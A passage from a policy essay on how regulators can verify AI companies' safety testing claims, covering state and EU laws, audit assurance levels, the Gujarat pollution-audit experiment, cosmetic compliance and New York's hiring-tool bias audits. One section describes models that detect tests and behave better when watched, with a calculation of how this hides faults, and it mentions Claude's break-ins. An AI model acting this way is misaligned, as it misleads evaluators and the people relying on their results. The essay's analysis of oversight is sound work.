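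The Carnegie report also recognises that much of the verification has yet to be done. It says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials must still decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. In its first year, SB 53 has given the state more claims but few new ways to test them. The two accounts differ more on how patient to be than on the facts.

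A regulator also needs people who can read a red team's logs, and there aren't many. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another went to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers went to OpenAI. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests the state is hiring from the same small group as the companies it oversees, which can presumably pay more.

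New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, will be quite similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. But the audit duty starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so the first compulsory reports are more than a year away.

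### Powers to test the model

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Office can require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to the source code. A company that supplies misleading information or refuses access faces the same maximum fine as for other violations. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that maximum is several hundred times the largest fine California can impose for one false statement.

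According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's code of practice generally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with the model before release. The AI Office may send more requests for documents to a developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, because it knows less about how that developer works.

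It is unclear how often the AI Office has the resources to use these powers. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also fund research and promote the use of AI, and only some work on the safety of models. Still, even a small team could check a few claims thoroughly each year, because so few companies build such models.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further still. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and Representative Ted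 Lieu called for a committee vote in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Several details of the bill would help a regulator check a claim:

- The verifier would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first.
- The assessment would have to describe any material limits on what the verifier could see.
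- The government could order another assessment at any time, to reproduce earlier findings or check whether a repair had worked.
- If new information showed that a favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This would give it a good reason to find faults. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury that its wilful misconduct caused.

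The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties on catastrophic risks, and would probably displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Overriding state law looks unlikely for now. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, written in early December, Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that it is basically ruled out for the rest of this Congress.

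These frontier laws wouldn't help anyone check the chatbot company. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concern disasters that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that sends sexual messages to one child falls outside them. American law therefore separates the credit from the means of checking it, because the Texas credit could cover everyday harms but the audits in Illinois and the federal bill are for catastrophes.

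### What an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
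| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, the company did what it says it did | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no major undisclosed training runs and few hidden safety gaps | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The claim holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

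An AAL-1 auditor could tell the attorney general that the repaired chatbot behaved properly in three weeks of tests, but would largely take the company's word for what happened in March. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the red team's tests, read the records of who approved the June repair, interview staff and confirm that the model under test is the one on sale. These checks cover most of the seven facts. They could also catch a company that showed only its favourable results, if it did so in the areas the auditor sampled.

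However, an AAL-2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to know how safe it is, but riskier for one trying to escape a fine. A regulator might accept AAL-2 for a small credit and investigate more closely when the credit is worth hundreds of millions.

A much deeper check isn't yet possible. AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power closely enough to reveal a training run it never mentioned. This is technically difficult to do well, and somebody also has to prove that the records are genuine. Auditors would need years of access to every model and to internal messages about safety, and they would have to keep the company's secrets. Secure systems for this kind of work exist, but Brundage and colleagues report that a leading one had been tried only on small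 models that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues would also require somebody other than the developer to pay for the audits.

AAL-4 would need computer chips that can prove what software they ran, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams. The proposal compares this to verifying an arms-control treaty. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and it described both dates as uncertain.

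Even the cheapest level could cost too much for a smaller developer. With a 90% credit, testing and disclosing was only $40,000 cheaper for the chatbot company than not testing. If it also had to buy a $300,000 audit whenever it claimed the credit, its average cost would rise by $60,000 and it would stop testing. Checking one claim should cost less than auditing a whole system, but the company would still stop testing if each check cost more than about $200,000.

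The state could pay for the audits itself, or it could audit only some of the claims. If it audited one claim in five, chosen at random, and charged the company for each audit, companies would pay an average of only $12,000 per claim.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment that tested random checks of this kind with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and send the readings to the regulator.

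The system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anybody checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking the readings properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, and many auditors evidently didn't take all of them.

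The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
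- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. According to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings.

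Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Honest audits probably wouldn't have reduced emissions if the regulator had ignored them.

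The experiment introduced all the changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but the researchers think the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone repeats a fifth of the readings to check them.

### Who chooses the AI auditor

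AI developers now choose and pay their own outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, described the same "soft pressure" at a state Senate hearing, according to the station's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as the Gujarat auditors did, but nobody has checked by repeating a random fifth of their tests.

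In September 2026 California passed two laws on these auditors. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In November a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended making outside testing compulsory, licensing the auditors, and considering whether state officials should assign them to companies. None of these recommendations is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

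If the state assigned verifiers, it would copy one part of the Gujarat package. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed copying another part, a common fund from which companies and governments would pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed that idea. The FRONTIER Act includes neither part, but its repeat assessments could work like the engineers' visits in Gujarat if the government ordered them at random and gave them to a different verifier.

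The effect may be smaller in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If the state assigns auditors at random from a pool of four, each company will soon get the same ones again, so the auditors will still want to stay on good terms with it. Measurement is a bigger problem, because two honest red teams may find very different faults.

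A regulator could partly check the claim by having an outsider repeat the company's own test. Suppose the red team recorded 40 bad replies in 1,000 conversations, and the company has kept the version it tested. The outsider enters the same prompts into that version. The model's answers vary, so the second count might easily be 30 or 50. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a count of 90, and the regulator should then ask how the team graded the first set.

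Repeating a test can't show that the red team asked the right questions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring reports it. The state could do something similar by having an outsider put ten faults into a copy of the chatbot and giving it to the company's red team as an ordinary new version. A clean result elsewhere would deserve some trust if the team had found nine of the faults, but not if it had found only two. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a good score wouldn't prove that the team had found everything.

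### Employees who know what is missing

Until something like AAL-3 exists, a regulator is most likely to learn about a hidden test from an employee who took part in it. Suppose the chatbot company claims that its five testers found the fault on 2 March, when they had really found it the previous year. If each tester independently has a 10% chance of telling the state, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If only two people had seen the results, it would be 19%. Lawyers advise companies to protect privilege by sharing findings with as few people as possible, and following that advice also makes a false claim less likely to be exposed. In practice the testers don't decide independently, because they share a manager and perhaps own stock in the company.

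SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage catastrophic risks. The company can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The chatbot company's testers would have to rely on an older, broader California law, which protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of any statute.

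SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, which is a large gap. Many of the people who know what a red team actually did are contractors, including the outside testers OpenAI hires and the company that built Anthropic's hacking tests. The bill originally covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The governor's panel recommended covering both contractors and former employees.

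Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office takes reports through an online tool, as Kodama and Chen describe. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a serious incident in confidence but wouldn't protect an employee who did so from being fired.

Legal protection helps only if employees know about it and expect somebody to act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* paraphrases an employee of a frontier company who didn't know the firm's reporting procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. In its preliminary survey results, very few insiders trusted the government to respond quickly and knowledgeably, though the group campaigns on this issue and people who answer such a survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues. The group suggests an easily measured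 remedy, which is to require a company to show that 90% of a random sample of its staff can correctly answer 80% of a set of questions about their rights and how to report.

A penalty credit can also make whistleblowers more useful if a company loses the credit once a whistleblower has reported the violation, as under the EPA's policy. If the chatbot company's managers know that any of the five testers could safely report a violation to the attorney general, they have a good reason to report it first.

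## When the credit goes to paperwork

Suppose the attorney general gives the chatbot company's claim for credit to a lawyer who has a week to assess it. She can confirm in an hour that the company has a written testing policy and a dated report, both signed by a manager. To find out how hard the five testers tried, she would have to read hundreds of conversations and interview employees against the company's wishes. If the law gives credit for "a testing programme", she can approve the claim without reading the conversations or interviewing anyone.

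Companies then learn what the state accepts. Their lawyers turn the successful report into a template and recommend it to other clients. After a few years, officials are so used to seeing the same headings that a file without them starts to look suspicious. This can happen without anyone lying. The legislature wanted to reward testing, but a company can earn the credit by filling in the template, which in the chatbot example cost a quarter as much as a real test.

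### Cosmetic compliance

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) describes this problem across American corporate law. Courts and regulators reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. But the signs of one are "easily mimicked", and a court can hardly tell whether the programme worked, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can buy a code of conduct and some training, carry on as before, and pay less when the state catches it. Honest companies have to buy them too, because a judge may be harsh with a company that has none.

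Krawiec argues that the evidence for these programmes is too thin to justify so large a reward, though she doesn't think that most managers are insincere. In one survey she cites, nearly 99% of managers ranked the support of top management above codes and training as a way to encourage ethical conduct. She also reports that research had found no correlation between the programmes recommended in the federal Sentencing Guidelines and lower misconduct. But a real benefit might not show up in the figures, because companies with a history of trouble may adopt more elaborate programmes, and a good programme finds violations that would otherwise stay hidden.

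The Guidelines offer up to 60% off a fine for an effective programme, yet only two organisations received the reduction between 1994 and 2001. Krawiec warns against concluding that the credit doesn't matter. Most organisations sentenced in court are small companies, which often can't afford a programme and lose the credit anyway because senior managers took part in the crime. Large companies usually negotiate a settlement or a plea, where she finds that their programmes influence the outcome. If she is right, the credit matters most in negotiations, where outsiders can't easily see how closely prosecutors examined the programme.

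Judges can make the problem worse. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that in employment discrimination law, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in court. For example, Krawiec quotes a 1997 opinion in which federal appeals judges wrote that a written sexual harassment policy "goes a long way" towards rebutting a claim that the employer was reckless or malicious.

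Krieger, Best and Edelman then measured the effect in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), using a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers did much better when the judge relied on the existence of a policy or procedure without examining whether it worked.

This doesn't prove that the policies won the cases. Judges write their opinions after making up their minds, so a judge who favours the employer for other reasons may mention the policy to support the result. Some employers with policies presumably also discriminate less. But lawyers read these opinions when they advise clients, and they will conclude from praise of an unexamined policy that having one is enough, whatever decided the case.

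Krawiec acknowledges, however, that judges have often found employers' policies inadequate, and that plaintiffs' lawyers now ask how much an employer spent on training, what the sessions contained and how expert the trainers were. Albiston's *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might work after all. Albiston was one of Edelman's co-authors in 2011, so the question comes from a sympathetic colleague, but it is the right one for anyone drafting a clause.

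Krawiec counts Arlen and Kraakman among the supporters of the sentencing credit. But they support crediting a firm that honestly missed a problem only if courts can tell whether it hid something, and Krawiec argues that courts usually can't.

### New York City's bias audits

The Texas defence has no case history yet, so the closest AI evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, summarises it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use software to help choose whom to hire or promote only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and job candidates have received notice.

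The auditor must be independent and must compare how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. But the law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects half as many Black applicants as white ones, from equal numbers of each, can comply by publishing the figure. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the city's guidance doesn't require the employer to act on the result. The law offers no penalty credit, but it makes a document the measure of compliance, as a badly drafted credit would.

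Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for these documents about four months after the law took effect. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

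Nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit that outsiders could find broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached some other way. Two employers could use identical software and correctly reach different answers about whether they needed an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer might have no tool that the law covers, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

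Some employers probably paid for an audit and then kept it private. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who did this. They also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths (0.8) ratio. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer had taken its report down before the students began searching, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

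Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. A single violation that continues for a year costs at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become the main evidence in a much larger discrimination suit. Publishing a bad ratio is still risky even though President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to claims based on unequal results. New York State expressly recognised such claims in its human rights law that December.

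Supporters of audit-based mitigation clauses could fairly cite this as evidence. Employers had to publish something that could hurt them and got nothing in return, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour for these audits. A credit might well have produced more reports, though it is less clear that the reports would have been better.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such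 audits do not show how the tool treats real people, but an employer can post one under the same heading as a careful audit.

The audits based on real applicants had problems too. Employers may pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit with little or none of its own data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%. The ratio is 0.9, which looks fine. But if another 50 applicants didn't give their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the Black selection rate is actually 36% and the ratio 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants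 resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Still, employers published some unflattering results. In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, though the overall share of low ratios could still be small because each audit contains many ratios. The auditors' summaries were more favorable. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

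### Nobody read the reports

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

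The state's auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union. Employers that had published nothing therefore had little to fear from the department's check. A regulator that gives credit for documents can easily end up scrutinizing those that submit them and overlooking those that don't, because a file gives it something to review.

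DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, conducts bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

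The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and cites Local Law 144 as an example of the rules on algorithms that the department enforces. Having even a few people who can recognise a random-number function would be a considerable improvement. In October 2026 DCWP and two other city agencies warned that companies can't escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

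### Two reports on one model

Red-team reports have no formula, unlike bias audits, so two very different tests can look even more alike. Suppose the chatbot company repairs its chatbot in June and has two outside teams test it. Both teams write that five testers held 400 conversations over a week and covered all twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Both report that the chatbot gave no sexual replies to testers posing as children, and that they found twelve lesser problems, all of which the company has fixed.

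| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Two testers have investigated online grooming, and all five know how teenagers write | Temporary staff read prompts from a list |
| Time | 200 hours, or 30 minutes per conversation | 20 hours, or three minutes per conversation |
| Access | The public app, and the model without its filters | The public app only |
| Coverage | Long conversations in English and Spanish, some continuing over several days | Single questions in English |
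| Freedom to report | The report goes straight to the board | A product manager removed two findings from a draft |

The state's lawyer would probably give both reports the same credit. But if the repaired chatbot still makes sexual remarks after an hour of friendly conversation, Team A has some chance of finding out and Team B has almost none.

A form with fields for hours worked, the length of each conversation and the kind of access would show some of these differences. Skill is harder to record, and the two deleted findings would not appear on any form that the product manager filled in. New York's rules have a similar gap. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine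 the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

Even Team A's clean result deserves only limited trust. If a team sees no bad replies in 400 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If children hold 20,000 conversations a day with the chatbot, that rate would mean up to about 150 bad ones daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the children's, but an adult may not imitate a fourteen-year-old convincingly.

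Another problem is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers inside and outside the large laboratories have found that some models then behave better than in ordinary use. Suppose the chatbot gives a sexual reply in one of every hundred real conversations, but detects four out of five test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. The testers would then see one bad reply in 500 conversations. Team A's chance of seeing nothing wrong in 400 conversations would rise from about 2% to 45%, through no fault of its testers.

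The opposite can also happen if a model does something in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, which is how Anthropic at first explained Claude's break-ins. Developers can reduce both errors by making tests more realistic and by checking a sample of real conversations after release. Checking real conversations avoids the test altogether, but somebody has to read children's private messages, and any harm has already happened.

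### What "substantial compliance" shows

Texas requires substantial compliance with a recognised framework, such as NIST's profile, when a company finds a violation through internal review. Either team's report could help the chatbot company show this, since it would be reasonable evidence that the company had measured its risks.

The word "substantially" makes the condition even easier to meet. Suppose a company carries out 90 of the 100 actions a framework suggests. A court might well call that substantial. But if the other ten called for independent testers and freedom to report bad news, the company has skipped the actions most likely to find a violation.

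A company that complies with a framework should be able to name the person who received the red team's report and explain how that person decided what to do. A company that can't probably didn't have much of a programme. Compliance therefore works better as a minimum requirement, which lets the state reject the weakest claims quickly, than as proof that a company deserves the credit.

### What paperwork is good for

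Documents still have uses. Wright and colleagues end a critical study by arguing that New York's law is most likely to change the industry by getting employers into the habit of stopping to measure what their tools do, record the results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, though perhaps only to avoid the audit.

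If enough people can read a document, someone may also notice its weakness. Gerchick and colleagues discovered the random scores because the law had made employers publish their audits. Had the employers shown the reports only to a busy official, the trick might never have been noticed. This supports publishing at least the method of any test that earns a credit, even when the company has good reasons to keep the prompts secret.

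Requiring a named executive to certify the test also helps, because it gives someone inside the company a personal reason to ask what the testers did. A written statement also gives the state something to punish if it is a lie, but only if the law requires statements specific enough to be clearly false. Team B wrote that five testers "spent a week" on the work, which was misleading but arguably true, since they did come in every day. If the form had required the number of hours, Team B would have had to report 20 or lie.

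Audit records also have to be preserved. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. They recommend that companies keep earlier audits available and send each one to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, each with the tool's version number.

### Drafting against the paper programme

The most direct remedy is to reduce the penalty for a violation only if the company found and fixed that particular violation. If a parent later reports a sexual conversation, the twelve small problems that Team B found don't reduce the penalty, because none of them was the one that hurt the child. The company also can't benefit from collecting trivial faults, since fixing each one reduces only the penalty for that fault. But Team A's work earns no credit either if it missed the fault, so the company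 has less reason to hire Team A.

A legislature could offer a smaller credit for a good test that missed the violation. But in the chatbot example, a $0.05 million paper programme becomes cheaper than doing nothing once the credit exceeds 10%. Minimum standards for the test can help, mainly by making a sham more expensive. Suppose the law requires 200 logged hours, experienced testers and access to the model without its filters, and the cheapest sham that meets these terms costs $0.15 million. The credit could then go as high as 30% before the sham saved the company money, and a company spending that much might as well do some of the testing properly.

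Standards also have limits. New York's rules for bias audits define the ratio by comparing each group with the most favoured one, so no ratio should exceed one. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained a ratio above one, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. If auditors can't agree on how to calculate a ratio, they will agree even less about what counts as an experienced red-teamer. A fixed list of requirements would also become another template for developers to fill in, so it is better to leave the list to an agency that can revise it every year than to write it into a statute.

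Denying the credit for repeated violations makes it harder for a company to reduce its penalties every year with the same apology. The EPA's version of this rule would be too strict for models that developers often retrain. A fairer rule would deny the whole credit for a repeat if the company released the new version without first rerunning the conversations that had exposed the fault. If the company did rerun them, and the fault came back in a form they couldn't reveal, it would keep part of the credit.

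The credit should also expire. A bias audit in New York is valid for one year, but the maker of a hiring tool can change the tool a week after the auditor leaves. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a better ratio in the second year reflected a better tool, because the reports they compared often gave no version number. Some second-year audits also appeared to use data from the same period as the first-year audits.

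Tying the expiry to changes in the model makes more sense, as long as the law doesn't count every change. Developers constantly adjust filters and hidden instructions. If each weekly adjustment required another $200,000 test, the chatbot company would spend over $10 million a year, more than the fine it was trying to reduce. For small changes, the company could keep its credit by rerunning a sample of the old test conversations and showing that the results were no worse. A new underlying model or a major new feature would require a full test. If the company gave its chatbot a long-term memory in July, for example, the June reports would no longer count, because neither team had tested a chatbot that could remember a child for months.

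## Liability shields granted in advance for publishing reports or passing an audit

Lawmakers have also proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits before anyone has found anything wrong. If a developer publishes safety documents or submits to an outside body, people whom its product later injures can't sue it, or find it harder to win. This protection is broader than a penalty credit, which reduces what a company owes the state for one violation. It covers every fault of a certain kind, including faults nobody knows about yet, and much of the money it saves the developer would have gone to injured people.

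The incentives differ too. Under a well-drafted credit, the chatbot company saves money only if its testers find the fault and report it. Under a shield, it would save money by having the right documents on its website, even if its testers never looked for that fault. Because the shield would already protect the company completely, more testing would give it no further protection.

A shield does address a company's liability to a child's parents, which the credit doesn't. A legislature can waive that liability, but the attorney general can't.

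By December 2026 none of these proposals had given a developer a shield.

| Proposal | Who would get protection | What they would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate, 2025 | Developers of AI that licensed professionals use | Publish technical documents and keep them current | In committee |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Frontier developers, for disasters | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
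| Dean Ball's proposal, 2025 | Frontier developers, for misuse by users | Meet a private body's standards | A research paper |
| SB 813, California, as introduced in 2025 | Anyone sued over a certified AI product | Use a product with a private body's certificate | Signed in September 2026, without the shield |
| Great American AI Act, draft, 2026 | Verification organisations | Hold a federal licence | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
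| FRONTIER Act, US House, 2026 | Verification organisations | Hold a federal licence | In committee |

### Immunity for publishing documents

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, concerns AI that a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. If the AI makes a mistake, the client can't sue the developer, provided that the developer has supplied

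- a public *model card*, which describes the training data, tests, performance, limitations and safeguards at least as rigorously as competitors do;
- a public *model specification*, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance for people who rate its answers;
- clear documentation for professionals about the product's known limitations and failures.

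The developer can withhold trade secrets from the specification only if they have nothing to do with safety, and it must justify each omission in writing. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, but it does cover mistakes whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen, which are the main subject of negligence law.

Under the bill, a developer that discovers a new and material way in which its product fails has 30 days to update the documents. If it misses the deadline and somebody gets hurt as a result, it loses its immunity for that injury. This comes closer than any of the other proposals to rewarding candour, and the warning goes directly to the people using the product. But the 30 days start with the discovery, so a developer that never looks for failures has nothing to add to the documents. The bill also doesn't require the developer to fix what it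 finds.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office quotes her as saying the RISE Act doesn't create "blanket immunity". That is fair, since the client can still sue the professional. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and the bill's planned start date passed a year ago.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offered immunity for much greater harm and required less in return. It covered only developers of the largest models, and only for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A harm counted only if the model had helped somebody create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or had done something on its own that would be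 a crime if a person did it. A developer that hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would have been immune if it had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a summary of its test results.

These conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and the developer chose the thresholds itself. The developer had to state whether it used outside assessors, but it did not have to use any. It could remove proprietary information without explaining why. The bill required the developer to follow the protocol only until release, so a developer that later stopped monitoring its model might have stayed immune unless a court found that reckless.

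A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's similar safety law. Large developers already have to comply with California's SB 53, so if a court had found the two laws similar enough, those developers could have received immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

SB 3444's size threshold is also odd. If a developer's carelessness contributed to 99 deaths, all 99 families could have sued it, but one more death would have ended every claim. Companies usually have more reason to prevent larger disasters, but the bill would have removed the threat of damages once the harm became catastrophic.

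One route to immunity was more demanding. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. The agency didn't have to find the models safe for the developer to receive immunity.

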